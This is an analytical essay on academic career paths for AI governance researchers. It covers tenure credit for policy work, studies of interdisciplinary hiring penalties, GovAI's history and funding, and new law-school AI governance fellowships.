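Security scholars have argued for years about whether universities should reward professors for advising governments. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, complained in 2010 of a "cult of the irrelevant", in which academics write mainly for one another. He later proposed replacing some of the usual departmental structure with multidisciplinary departments organised around problems. AI governance would clearly fit in such a department if universities considered the problem important enough, but the department would still have to decide which discipline's standards to apply.

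Hiring committees have decent reasons to be cautious about policy reports. A report may have had no independent review, and its funder may have wanted a particular answer. Some professors also believe that basic research eventually produces better policy advice than work done to a deadline. These arguments support checking reports carefully, but they don't show that a good report deserves little credit.

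Maliniak and colleagues used a 2014 survey of American scholars of international relations to find out how much credit professors thought such work received. About 39% of the 4,123 people they identified replied. On a scale that set an article in a top peer-reviewed journal at 100, respondents rated how much other publications counted in tenure decisions at their own institution and how much they should count.

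On average, respondents said a policy report counts for slightly more than half as much as a top article and should count for about three quarters. They said an opinion piece in a newspaper or magazine counts for a little over a quarter and should count for more than a third. Professors with and without tenure gave similar answers. These numbers can't be treated as an exchange rate, and Maliniak and colleagues doubt that most professors would grant tenure for four additional blog posts instead of one more top article.

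The difference between the two answers is more informative. If most professors privately want policy work to count for more but expect their colleagues to disagree, each may advise students against it and vote cautiously, so the rule survives even though few support it. Maliniak and colleagues think something like this may be happening at research universities, where the difference was largest. Professors may also be more generous in a survey than when voting on a real colleague. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they include opinions but no tenure decisions.

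Respondents at teaching colleges thought their institutions already valued policy work about the right amount, so a college like Bowdoin is more promising for a researcher with several policy reports than its small size might suggest. Respondents in professional schools of international affairs reported more credit for policy work than those in political science departments.

Professional schools still expect scholarly publication. In *Policy School Deans Want It All*, Desch, Goldgeier and colleagues (2022) surveyed the deans of these schools and the chairs of the top 50 political science departments. Both groups treated peer-reviewed work in leading journals and with university presses as central to tenure decisions, and the deans also expected significant public and policy engagement. In the Volcker interviews, 31 of the 34 respondents said their schools favoured research for scholars over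 research for practitioners, and none said the opposite.

Bertucci (2015), in *Why, and How, to Bridge the “Gap” Before Tenure*, accepts that waiting until after tenure to write for policy outlets is sound advice, since tenure committees tend to ignore such work, but argues that there are good strategic reasons to start earlier, including the job market. A well-known report might get a researcher a job interview but count for little in the tenure review six years later. Waiting has an unusual drawback in AI governance, because Congress may settle a question before a researcher gets tenure and is free to write about it.

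The 2014 survey predates nearly all research on frontier AI, and attitudes may have changed. But Times Higher Education's *Policy impact undervalued by universities, say social scientists* reports a more recent survey by the publisher Sage in which social scientists still generally felt that their universities undervalued work that affects policy.

### One CV before four committees

A hypothetical candidate has a PhD in political science and a dissertation on how states verify arms agreements. Since starting the PhD, she has written two technical reports for a governance institute on inspecting data centres, each with three colleagues. She has also published a sole-authored law review article on whether an American agency could order such inspections, and a machine learning paper with five co-authors on detecting undeclared training runs. All four publications concern the same problem, and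 an official trying to solve it would want to read all of them.

The law school committee would like the article because it is in the right format, she wrote it alone, and it answers a question a court might face. But she has no law degree, so at most schools her application would probably fail before anyone discussed the article.

**The political science committee** would see that she has the right doctorate but no article in a political science journal. Its members may be unsure how to judge a law review that students edit. They may not know how selective the machine learning conference was or which of the six authors had the main idea. The reports would show that she works hard and knows important people, but the department would have to justify hiring her to the dean on other grounds. She would probably lose a general post in international relations to someone with one good article from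 a dissertation. Penn State might be more interested, since the machine learning paper suggests technical skill, but only if she could teach causal inference.

In security studies, the dissertation would help her most. She knows the history of arms control and has worked on a new version of it, and the reports could be useful to the officials her students hope to work for. The committee would ask whether she reads Chinese and whether she has dealt with a defence ministry. If the post is in a political science department, her lack of journal articles would hurt her as much as before.

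An interdisciplinary school of international affairs might count more of her work. The *Academic Unit Criteria to Be Applied in Faculty Actions for Tenure-Line Faculty* (2023) at American University's School of International Service accepts law journals as equivalent to peer-reviewed ones in the fields that use them. Candidates must specify their contributions to joint work and explain the standing of outlets without an established ranking. She could therefore make a case for the law article and perhaps for the machine learning paper. The reports could help show her influence, but the rules do not normally let unrefereed work replace refereed work. These are tenure standards, so a hiring committee would have to guess whether she could meet them within about six years.

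**The policy school committee** is the most likely to have someone who appreciates each item. An economist may be able to follow the machine learning paper, a former official will understand why the reports matter, and a political scientist will recognise the dissertation's subject. But the economist and the political scientist may both conclude that she has published nothing in a journal they respect. She also lacks the years in government that would make her an obvious candidate for professor of the practice. She could well reach the final round if the school wants someone in technology policy, but she has no chance if it wants an economist.

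Suppose she had instead spent that time turning her dissertation into two articles for respected international relations journals, and had not written the law article or the machine learning paper. The political science committee would take her much more seriously, and so would the other two committees that hire people with her doctorate. The law school would still want a law degree. She would know less about what an agency can legally order or what an inspector can technically detect, but the three committees that now preferred her probably wouldn't notice.

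With the original CV, she would probably do best to write one article from the dissertation and send it to a leading security journal. The article doesn't need to mention data centres.

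## What large studies of academic careers found

The largest studies of academic careers cover researchers in general, and none identifies people who work on AI governance, so their evidence on governance researchers is indirect. But they test a closely related idea, that drawing on several disciplines harms a researcher's career.

The most relevant study is *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, by Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025). They combined staff lists, dissertation records and publications to find the first posts of 32,977 tenure-track faculty at 355 American universities who received their doctorates between 2005 and 2018.

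### The interdisciplinarity score

Zheng and colleagues took the papers that each person published around the time of the PhD and sorted the references into 144 disciplines. They then gave each paper an interdisciplinarity score, the Rao–Stirling index:

*D* = 1 − Σ<sub>*ij*</sub> *s*<sub>*ij*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*j*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of a paper's references in discipline *i*, and *s*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the similarity of disciplines *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1. Two disciplines are similar if their papers tend to cite the same range of fields. The sum covers every pair, including each discipline paired with itself, which has a similarity of 1. A paper that cites only one discipline scores 0, and a paper that cites many unrelated ones scores closer to 1.

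Suppose that 80% of a paper's references are to political science and 20% to computer science, and that the similarity between the two is 0.1 (an invented figure). The score is

1 − (0.8² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.29.

If the share of computer science rises to 30%, the score rises to 0.38. If the 20% goes to law instead, and law has a similarity of 0.5 to political science, the score is only 0.16.

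A person's score is the median for the papers they published from four years before graduation to one year after. The score depends on what they cite rather than what they study, so a thesis on AI treaties that cites only international relations journals would score low, even though a hiring committee might find the topic unusual. Someone who wrote one purely legal article and one purely political one could also score low. Zheng and colleagues checked for this by pooling all of a person's references, and the results were similar.

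The score also depends on Web of Science, so it leaves out reports from governance institutes and probably many law review articles. About 30% of the faculty had no recorded paper from their PhD years, so Zheng and colleagues had to drop them.

### First posts at top universities

Zheng and colleagues ranked universities within each subfield by how well they placed their graduates as professors. They then compared people with similar records, allowing for the rank of the doctoral university, graduation year, gender, publications, citations, number of collaborators, and the adviser's gender, seniority and output.

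In the social sciences, each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 10.5% lower odds of a first post at a university in the top 5%. In the natural sciences, engineering and health, the odds were 11.2% to 13.1% lower. Mathematics and computing showed no clear overall penalty, which is encouraging for computer scientists who work on governance.

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a candidate with a 10% chance of a top post has odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. Reducing these odds by 10.5% gives 0.099, a probability of about 9%. If 100 such candidates all had scores 0.1 higher, about one fewer would get a top post. Scores 0.3 higher would reduce each candidate's chance to about 7.4% if the same relationship held throughout.

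The penalty shrank as Zheng and colleagues widened their definition of a top university from the best 5% to the best 20%. It was also largest among people with doctorates from highly ranked universities. The finding therefore mostly concerns who gets the most prestigious posts, whereas many governance researchers would be happy with a permanent post anywhere.

A more serious limit is that the sample includes only people who got tenure-track posts, which could distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 narrow PhDs get 10 posts at top universities and 90 elsewhere, while 1,000 interdisciplinary PhDs get 10 at top universities and 150 elsewhere. Among those with posts, 10% of the narrow group but only about 6% of the interdisciplinary group are at top universities. This looks like a penalty for interdisciplinary PhDs, although they were just as likely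 to get a top post and more likely to get a post at all. If they had instead got 8 top posts and 42 others, 16% of those with posts would be at top universities, and they would appear to have an advantage despite being less likely to get a top post or any post.

The comparison can't establish cause either. Interdisciplinary researchers may apply to fewer top departments or turn down more of their offers. Some may have chosen broad topics because their narrower work was going badly, and the controls would only partly account for this.

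### Moving to another field

The penalty fell mainly on people who found posts in the field of their doctorate. People who changed fields made up 22% of the sample but almost 30% of those hired by top-5% universities, so leaving one's discipline is compatible with a prestigious post. In the social sciences, a rise of 0.1 in the score was associated with a 0.10 percentage point higher probability of a top-10% post in a distant field, or one more such post per 1,000 people.

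People with high scores change fields more often, so more of them will end up in distant fields at every kind of university, including the best. This is a simpler explanation than the idea that distant departments welcome interdisciplinary candidates. Among social scientists who had moved to a distant field, Zheng and colleagues found no significant relationship between the score and getting a top-10% post. Among those who had moved to a closely related field, each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with about 14% lower odds of getting such a post, compared with about 8% for those who stayed in their field, though the 14% estimate is much less precise.

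This is not very reassuring for a political scientist who applies to a policy school. The study's eight social science subfields don't include public policy, so a political scientist at a policy school may well count as having stayed in politics, or at best as having moved to a nearby subfield, and both groups showed a penalty.

Law is not on the list. A political scientist applying to a law school can take only a general idea from the study, that a department in a distant field may not hold broad reading against an outsider. Lacking a law degree will usually matter far more.

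The data on field changes are also unreliable. Zheng and colleagues did not know the doctoral department of 78% of the faculty they had matched to dissertations, so they used a model to infer it from the dissertation's subject headings. In tests, the model chose the right subfield 86% of the time. If it was equally accurate for that 78%, about 11% of all the matched faculty would have the wrong doctoral field, a large share compared with the 22% who count as having moved. Interdisciplinary dissertations are probably the hardest to classify, so some of the apparent movers with high scores may never have changed fields.

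Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore come closest to showing that crossing fields does no harm. People hired from other fields published 6.3% more papers in their first five years than people hired in their own field, after allowing for gender, time since the doctorate, discipline and the university's prestige. But those from other fields had taken longer to get hired.

| Field that hired them | Years from doctorate to first post: same field | Years: different field |
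|---|---|---|
| Political science | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| International affairs | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Public administration | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Public policy | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| All fields | 5.4 | 7.1 |

Public policy schools hire most of their faculty from other fields, so it is surprising that these hires take a year and a half longer to arrive. They may have struggled to find a post or spent the time gaining government experience, which policy schools value. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude people who never got a post.

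Most people who changed departments did not change subjects. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore compared the topics of each person's papers before and after the move. They found that 43% published on the new field's topics both before and after, just over a third stayed with their old field's topics, and 13% switched from the old field's topics to the new one's. An AI governance researcher who wants a post in another discipline would probably do well to publish on its topics first, though nearly half of those who moved apparently had not.

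### The professors already there

Zheng and colleagues also scored 193,979 existing faculty in the departments that had hired the people in their sample. In the social sciences, the average score fell from 0.40 at universities on the edge of the top tenth to 0.35 at the very top. Departments with more interdisciplinary professors tended to hire more interdisciplinary newcomers, but the correlation was moderate (0.37) and left most of the variation unexplained.

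They then measured how far each newcomer's references differed from those of their future colleagues. People with low scores had references more like their colleagues', especially at highly ranked universities. Zheng and colleagues think this resemblance may help them get hired. That is plausible, but the two measures overlap, because someone who cites only political science will almost automatically resemble a department that does the same. Candidates also choose where to apply, and a researcher who cites machine-learning papers may avoid a department where nobody else reads them.

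Any penalty would affect women more if their research is broader on average. In this sample, women had an average score of 0.45 and men 0.41. Women in the social sciences were less likely than men to have a first post in the top 10%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Zheng and colleagues controlled for the score and other characteristics. Evidence on whether women's research is broader is mixed. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of doctoral theses that found women's research less interdisciplinary than men's. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, found no sign that women did more interdisciplinary work, although their sample was mostly men.

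### Papers, citations and journals

Leahey and colleagues studied 854 researchers at 52 centres where American universities work with industry, using a similar score and about 32,000 papers. A researcher at the 80th percentile for interdisciplinarity had 24 papers and 297 citations, compared with 26 papers and 253 citations for one at the 20th. But they calculated the citation figures as if both researchers had written the same number of papers. When they included the effect of writing fewer papers, the total effect of interdisciplinarity on citations became slightly negative.

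The same people also published less in years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so the difference isn't only due to who chooses such work. Their interdisciplinary papers were also more likely to attract either many citations or few. This variability is a bigger problem for someone with three papers and a tenure deadline than for a professor with fifty papers.

Leahey and colleagues expected journals to cause some of the delay in interdisciplinary work but found little evidence that they did. Among 711 articles in two journals, more interdisciplinary papers did not spend longer under review. The delay seemed to come earlier, while people were learning another field's ideas and working with colleagues trained differently. It was smaller for teams who had written together before and for researchers in fields where interdisciplinary work was common.

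They found that people who published in several disciplines, but kept each paper within one, wrote more papers than others. Combining distant fields in a single paper reduced output. Someone who studies data-centre inspections might therefore publish faster by writing a legal article and a separate one on arms control, even if an official would rather read both arguments together.

More recent research on journals supports the same conclusion. *Does interdisciplinarity pay*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, found that papers with interdisciplinary references had higher acceptance rates, while papers whose titles and abstracts crossed disciplines had lower ones. The lower rates disappeared if the paper also had diverse references or went to an interdisciplinary journal. This is evidence that interdisciplinary work does not face a general bias, because interdisciplinary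 references were associated with success at journals but with fewer top posts in Zheng and colleagues' data. A political scientist might reasonably cite computer scientists freely but write an abstract that other political scientists will recognise.

Zheng and colleagues found that people with high scores during the PhD went on to publish more over the following decade. The advantage was especially clear in the social sciences, the life and earth sciences, and biology and health. This finding is compatible with Leahey and colleagues' figures, though the two seem to conflict, because an interdisciplinary paper can take longer to write and still leave its author with more ideas and collaborators ten years later. Leahey and colleagues' sample was also older and included many engineers and natural scientists.

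### Grants and research assessment

The best evidence on grants comes from Australia and, unlike the hiring studies, includes unsuccessful applicants. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants had to choose their project's research fields from a list of 1,238 and give the percentage of the project that belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues used these percentages and the distance between the fields to score how interdisciplinary each proposal was, from 0 to 1.

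More interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to win funding. The estimated success rate was about 20.5% for a single-field proposal and 14.7% for one at the top of the interdisciplinarity scale. The pattern held after allowing for the main field, the type of university and the number of investigators, and it appeared in nearly all areas of research. The funding programme covers law as well as the social sciences, so the study includes at least one discipline that the American career studies lack.

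Bromham and colleagues give two explanations without choosing between them. Reviewers may not know enough to judge every part of a proposal, or the proposals may be weaker on average, perhaps because they are less focused. The scores can't distinguish these explanations because they record which fields a proposal covers but not its quality.

Interdisciplinary researchers can have a low success rate for proposals without losing out over a whole career. *Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which they started slowly but eventually won more grants, worth more money. Researchers whose contracts end before this advantage appears may not benefit from it.

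Britain also assesses completed research. Its Research Excellence Framework, a periodic national assessment that influences universities' public funding, uses subject panels, including one for law and another for politics and international studies. A politics department that wants a high grade has a reason to hire people whose publications its panel will value. An article on the legal powers of AI inspectors could go to either panel and might seem marginal to both. The Australian results make this worry reasonable, but they concern proposals, and a panel may find a finished article easier to judge.

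Some British researchers see other problems as more pressing. In a survey for *Navigating interdisciplinary coastal research in the UK*, demanding workloads, a lack of jobs and a lack of suitable funding had each affected half of the early-career respondents. Lack of recognition for interdisciplinary work was among the least common complaints. Most of these problems affect narrow specialists too. However, coastal science is an established subject, and people who had given up on research were probably less likely to answer.

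### Who stops publishing

Berkes and colleagues followed 154,021 people who received doctorates in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013. They measured how interdisciplinary a paper was by the share of its references that fall outside its main discipline. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% of researchers had stopped publishing within about eight years, while more than half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers were still publishing after twenty. The top 1% is an extreme group, and many AI governance researchers may be only moderately interdisciplinary by this measure.

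Berkes and colleagues counted a career as over after five years without a publication. They took publication histories from PubMed, a biomedical database, so someone who moved into computer science might seem to have stopped publishing. The same problem would arise in a similar study of AI governance when researchers left a university for a governance institute.

Researchers who started out very interdisciplinary and kept publishing tended to become less so over time. Berkes and colleagues suggest these researchers may have been responding to career difficulties. Some of this narrowing would happen anyway, because people with extreme scores at one time tend to have less extreme ones later.

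In *Dissertators with Distantly Related Foci Face Divergent Near-Term Outcomes*, Kniffin, Hanks and colleagues (2020) found that people with interdisciplinary dissertations also earned less in their first year after the PhD. Among these people, those in lower-paying fields tended to earn more if they had combined distant topics. A political scientist who has learned some computer science might therefore earn more than one who has combined politics with history, though the study does not test that case.

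### The defence of disciplinary hiring

Departments have a good reason to prefer candidates from their own discipline, because they can judge them. Political scientists might be impressed by a paper on detecting undeclared training runs that a computer scientist would find trivial. Tenure can commit a university to someone for thirty years, so it is sensible to be cautious about work that nobody in the department can check.

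Disciplines also make research easier. In *NanoInfoBio*, a case study of a British interdisciplinary project, Jacobs and Amos (2012) describe how a discipline gives its members a shared vocabulary and limits the information they have to consider. Without a shared vocabulary, collaborators can use the same word, such as "model", for different things.

The main reply is that departments may be poor judges of what makes interdisciplinary work valuable. Bammer argues in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded* that reviewers from a single discipline may be ill-equipped to assess how a project will integrate different kinds of knowledge. A lawyer and a computer scientist could each approve their half of a proposal for inspecting data centres without noticing that the law forbids the inspections it needs. Bammer suggests that different kinds of interdisciplinary research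 may need different review processes. A department could similarly add an outside member to its hiring committee.

If every department is cautious, a new subject can also end up with no department willing to take it up. Jacobs and Amos repeat an argument that bioinformatics, the use of computing to study biological data, developed late because neither biology nor computer science departments took it up at first. It later thrived, but this doesn't show that AI governance will too, since people are much less likely to remember the subjects that departments were right to ignore.

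The best statistical evidence against the defence is that interdisciplinary faculty in Zheng and colleagues' data went on to publish more than other faculty, with the largest advantage at top universities. If top departments judged everyone equally well, the interdisciplinary people they hired should do about as well as the rest. The difference could mean that departments demand more of interdisciplinary candidates and turn away some who would have succeeded.

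But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the interdisciplinary faculty did not receive more citations per paper after adjustment for field and year, and a department may care more about quality than quantity. A few extremely productive people could also raise the average even if the department had been right to reject everyone it turned down. A better test would compare candidates whom committees narrowly hired with those they narrowly rejected, which would require the committees' own rankings.

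## Institutes and fellowships outside ordinary departments

Governance institutes, which are research bodies outside ordinary departments, pay some people to study AI governance full time. More recently, one institute and one law school have advertised fellowships that aim to prepare AI governance researchers for ordinary professorships.

### GovAI's move out of Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) traces its history to a research group at Yale in 2016 and a programme at Oxford in 2017. Allan Dafoe founded the centre in 2018, the year he published his research agenda. It was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran.

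In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI company. According to *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, Oxford would not let him hold both jobs, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. GovAI therefore became an independent nonprofit, which it expected would also make its administrative costs much lower. Most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

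Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, after 19 years, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Oxford University shuts down Elon Musk’s favored transhumanist institute* (2024). If GovAI had stayed there, it would have had to move to another part of the university or leave anyway.

GovAI had 40 staff at the end of 2025, up from about 30 a year earlier, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people, nearly the size of the average American political science department. Spending almost doubled in 2025, to $11.9 million. GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and is setting up an office in Washington. It also lends staff to the British government and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

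Some of GovAI's research would be hard to place in a department. In December 2025 Luca Righetti published a report on using tests of an AI model's biological knowledge to estimate risk. He considered a case in which AI raises the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates, with high uncertainty. A regulator could use this estimate to decide which models to worry about, but a political science department would probably want research that tests a theory.

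### Hiring without degree rules

GovAI's main research posts have "no strict educational requirements", according to GovAI's *Research Fellow*. The contracts last two years and can be renewed. Applicants submit a written application, take an abstract reasoning test and complete one or two paid work tests. Those who advance write a detailed plan for their first two years of research, then go through two interviews and reference checks.

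This process would suit the hypothetical political scientist whose reports on data centres counted for little with a hiring committee in her own discipline. She could show what she can do without first explaining where she had published. Unlike a dissertation, though, a short work test can't show whether someone will finish a difficult three-year project.

Credentials still matter at GovAI. Its executive director and its director of talent both have Oxford doctorates, though the official biography of its director of policy and research lists policy roles but no degree. The best candidates for research posts typically have several years of relevant experience.

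GovAI offers one-year visiting posts and three-month fellowships for people with less experience. Its annual report gives the number of three-month fellows in 2025 as 74 in one place and 81 in another. GovAI received 18,000 applications that year, or about 220 to 240 for each place. Dropping the degree requirement lets more people apply, but entry is still hard because there are so few places.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) has stayed inside the university. It lists doctoral students from Oxford's Centre for Socio-Legal Studies and Big Data Institute, as well as a former adviser to the American climate envoy. These students can earn a doctorate in an established field while working with AI governance specialists, which is useful if they later want a professorship. GovAI cannot award degrees but has close links to universities. Its board includes an assistant professor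 of political science at George Washington University, a research professor at Cambridge and a senior researcher at AIGI.

### Two fellowships for the law market

Donors were funding AI governance fellowships in law schools before GovAI existed in its present form. In May 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of $1,536,222 for a fellowship, research and meetings on governing advanced AI, according to its *UCLA School of Law*.

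The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, has a similar background to GovAI. It began in 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project, and EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* traces the idea to an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. In 2026 LawAI advertised its first academic fellowship for people who want to become American law professors. Fellows will spend most of their time writing articles for law journals. LawAI will pair each fellow with an academic mentor, hold practice interviews and give detailed feedback on job applications. It will also pay for travel to conferences and job talks, and can fund editing and footnote checking. Applications for the fellowship closed on 31 July 2026.

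In April 2026, the University of Alabama's law school advertised for its first AI Risk Governance Fellow on the job board of ISACA, an association for information-systems auditors. The post is part of Yonathan Arbel's AI initiative. The fellow will do research, teach law students, organise scholarly events and help with media work. The school wants the fellow to succeed on the tenure-track job market and to help "establish and define a new field of legal scholarship".

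The terms differ considerably, both from each other and from GovAI's one-year post, described in GovAI's *Research Scholar*.

| | GovAI Research Scholar | LawAI academic fellow | Alabama fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months, not renewable | 2 years, possibly a third | 12 months, renewable once |
| Salary | £75,000–£95,000 in London; $100,000–$150,000 in Washington | $130,000 | "Nationally competitive" |
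| Teaching | Not part of the role | Optional | Required |
| Degree | None required | Strong law school record expected | JD or equivalent, such as a related PhD |
| Main aim | A career in AI governance | A law professorship | A law professorship |

Time to write is the most valuable thing these fellowships offer, but fellows have to apply for professorships well before their contracts end. The law school hiring market opens in August, roughly a year before most new professors start work. A LawAI fellow who began in September 2026 and wanted a professorship straight after a two-year term would have to enter the market in August 2027, which leaves eleven months to write a job talk paper. A third year would roughly double the writing time. An Alabama fellow who started in August 2026 would have to apply almost on arrival to avoid a gap after one year, so the possibility of renewal matters a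 great deal.

Having no required teaching is also a disadvantage, because a school that needs someone to teach may see a candidate who has never taught as a risk. LawAI recognises this and encourages fellows to find some teaching, though it can't guarantee them a place. Alabama's fellow will have less time for research but can show teaching experience.

Neither fellowship changes which degrees law schools expect when they hire. Alabama would consider someone with a related PhD and no law degree, but a political scientist could win that fellowship, publish two good law review articles, and still get no interviews at other law schools. LawAI's emphasis on law school results may be less welcoming, but it reflects what hiring committees later look for.

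The schemes don't add professorships either. Suppose that law schools want six AI governance specialists a year and that better fellowships raise the number of strong candidates from six to twelve. Six of them still won't get a post, however good their mentors were. The extra candidates could persuade some schools to hire in AI when they otherwise wouldn't have, particularly schools that look for the best scholar in any subject, but that would take several years to show up in hiring figures.

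### The symposium that lost its funding

Arbel and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Kevin Frazier, planned a symposium on AI safety at a leading law review to give the new subject prestige, which mentors and money can't easily provide. The review would invite papers, and the chosen authors would present them in person. The professors sought money for the speakers' flights and hotels through Manifund, a website where donors and their advisers fund projects. They argued that a successful symposium would make AI safety more credible among legal academics.

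Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, supported the grant but warned that the top law reviews might all decline. Around the end of 2023, Manifund told Salib that it could not pay because an unexpected rush of other grants had used up the available funds. There is no sign that the planned symposium took place.

Arbel and colleagues announced in 2024 that the organisers' wider group had created a Center for Law & AI Risk, where scholars can discuss drafts. The center is a cheap way to provide some of what a fellowship offers, especially to professors with no colleagues who work on AI, though it doesn't give them time off from teaching.

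Law reviews have also taken up AI independently of this symposium. The *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* held a symposium called "AI Governance at the Crossroads" on 28 February 2025, and the *Foreword* (2026) to the resulting issue calls for forward-looking AI governance. That journal specialises in technology, and hiring committees give most weight to general law reviews, but some of these have covered AI too. In 2025 the *Harvard Law Review* devoted its "Developments in the Law" feature to AI, and the *University of Chicago Law Review*'s online edition ran a symposium on how AI will change the law. Leading reviews are clearly now willing to publish articles on AI, though it is less certain whether their editors would be as interested in extreme risks.

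### Whether law has gone further

Law has the clearest examples of fellowships built around both AI governance and one discipline's job market. This is partly because most new law professors have held a fellowship, so LawAI and Alabama could adapt a familiar career step.

Political science, security studies and policy schools may offer similar fellowships under less specific titles. A postdoctoral fellowship in science policy or international security can give an AI researcher two years to write, even if the advertisement doesn't mention AI. The two law fellowships are therefore not evidence that the other fields offer less help overall.

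The University of Maryland's interdisciplinary AI institute has a fellowship that brings an experienced practitioner into the university, so it would not suit a new PhD who needs articles for a tenure-track application. UMD INFO College describes the first fellow, Lee Tiedrich, as a visiting professor of the practice who has spent her career in technology, law and policy. She has co-taught a course with professors from other disciplines and is a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report.

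Joint professorships are a longer-lasting alternative to fellowships. Noam Kolt, a co-author of the 2024 law and AI safety agenda, is an assistant professor in both the law faculty and the computer science school at the Hebrew University. Such a post addresses the question of where the researcher belongs, provided both units agree on how to judge the work.

### What researchers say about silos

On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast by the legal publication Lawfare and the University of Texas School of Law, Frazier, Hurwitz and Chilson (2025) discussed why universities contribute less to AI policy than they could. Frazier recalled that when he joined a law school, he wanted to write with computer scientists, economists and political scientists, and asked whether the papers would count towards tenure. The committee chair replied that Frazier might have written 1% of a paper and his co-author the other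 99%.

The chair's worry is reasonable when a committee has only a few papers to judge, but a law school could ask candidates to state what they contributed, as American University's School of International Service does.

Gus Hurwitz, who is based at the University of Pennsylvania's law school and mostly teaches engineering students, described the same difficulty for a law professor in an engineering department. He said such a department would expect him to supervise engineering doctorates and win engineering grants, and wouldn't know how to evaluate him because he does neither. He would like engineering and computer science programmes to hire tenured law professors, who could learn about the technology from colleagues nearby, but he thinks universities' incentives make this unlikely.

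Distance matters too, according to Frazier, who has heard people at Harvard Law School refuse to make the 13-minute walk to the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy. This helps explain why it can be worth paying rent to put everyone at an institute in one building.

These are the recollections of a few people at one event, and they don't show how common such experiences are. The speakers were not neutral about the subject either. Hurwitz asked why there should be "AI policy" at all, since nobody had a transistor policy or a steam engine policy, and existing law on property, accidents and communications covered those technologies. A colleague in criminal law had asked him whether there was anything substantive to say about AI in her field, and he thought that in many ways there was not.

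If Hurwitz is right, a fellowship meant to define a new field of AI law could train people for a specialism that law schools don't need. His argument is persuasive for crimes that people happen to commit with AI, because the crime is usually the same with or without it. It is less persuasive on questions such as how an inspector could verify the training of a frontier model. Nuclear power may be a better comparison there, since governments gave it its own statutes, agencies and inspectors.

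### Which degree to take

Advice to students has changed with the field. Around the end of 2021, careers advice in the effective altruism movement was that someone seeking a research post in AI policy would typically need to be able to get into a top-ten graduate school in a relevant subject, though which subject was left open. There were so few posts and mentors then that anyone who couldn't soon become one of about thirty leading researchers would find it very hard to enter the field.

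By March 2024, Arbel and colleagues were telling lawyers they could contribute without a background in mathematics or engineering. Arbel and Salib repeated this to students in September 2025, at a lunchtime talk that covered careers in AI governance. The talk's announcement, Harvard Law School's *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025), assumed no technical knowledge.

Hurwitz took the opposite view that same month. He thinks teaching engineers a little law and policy achieves much more than teaching law students a little engineering. His figures, 85% of the benefit for 15% of the work, are a rule of thumb. Frazier advised students to ask universities how they treat interdisciplinary work before choosing one.

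Which degree to get depends on the job. American law schools expect a law degree and American political science departments expect a political science degree, while GovAI requires neither. A student who is sure about the subject but unsure about the job should probably consider the jobs they would like and get the degree required by the one with the strictest requirements, because institutes will accept it as well. But either degree takes years, and AI policy may look very different by the time the student finishes.

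### Funders and independence

The most obvious drawback of institutes and fellowships is job insecurity. A researcher could spend three months as a GovAI fellow, a year as a Research Scholar and two years as a Research Fellow, passing a selection process each time, and still have no permanent post. Assistant professors can lose their jobs too, but they usually have about six years before the tenure decision. Short contracts also discourage slow work, such as learning Mandarin or collecting data over a decade.

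Most of the money has come from a few philanthropic donors. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given a little over $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds a little over $170,000. Open Philanthropy's share of the three donors' total was about four fifths. In 2025, GovAI's main funders included Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview Philanthropy. GovAI's annual report does not give their shares.

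The same grant-maker supports much of the surrounding field. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, due in January 2026, offered money for research, training and organisations in AI policy, law and international coordination. People also move between funders and institutes. Helen Toner, who investigated the 2017 UCLA grant for Open Philanthropy, now sits on GovAI's board. This is not improper and is often how small fields work, but a researcher who loses one funder's confidence may have few others to approach, and a change in that funder's priorities could affect several employers at once.

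Universities also take donors' money, including the $50 million behind Bowdoin's AI posts, but their tenured professors can usually keep working after a donor loses interest.

GovAI's ties to AI companies have also raised concerns about conflicts of interest. When GovAI announced that it was leaving Oxford, a reader pointed out that Dafoe, a DeepMind employee, would be helping to lead an organisation that studied the regulation of companies like DeepMind. Oxford's refusal to allow a dual appointment had inconvenienced GovAI, but it would have prevented this conflict. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from the relevant decisions, and it later published a conflict-of-interest policy. The 2025 report does not list Dafoe among the senior leaders or board members, so this conflict seems to have ended. But GovAI still advises AI companies on their safety policies, and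 some of its alumni go on to work for them.

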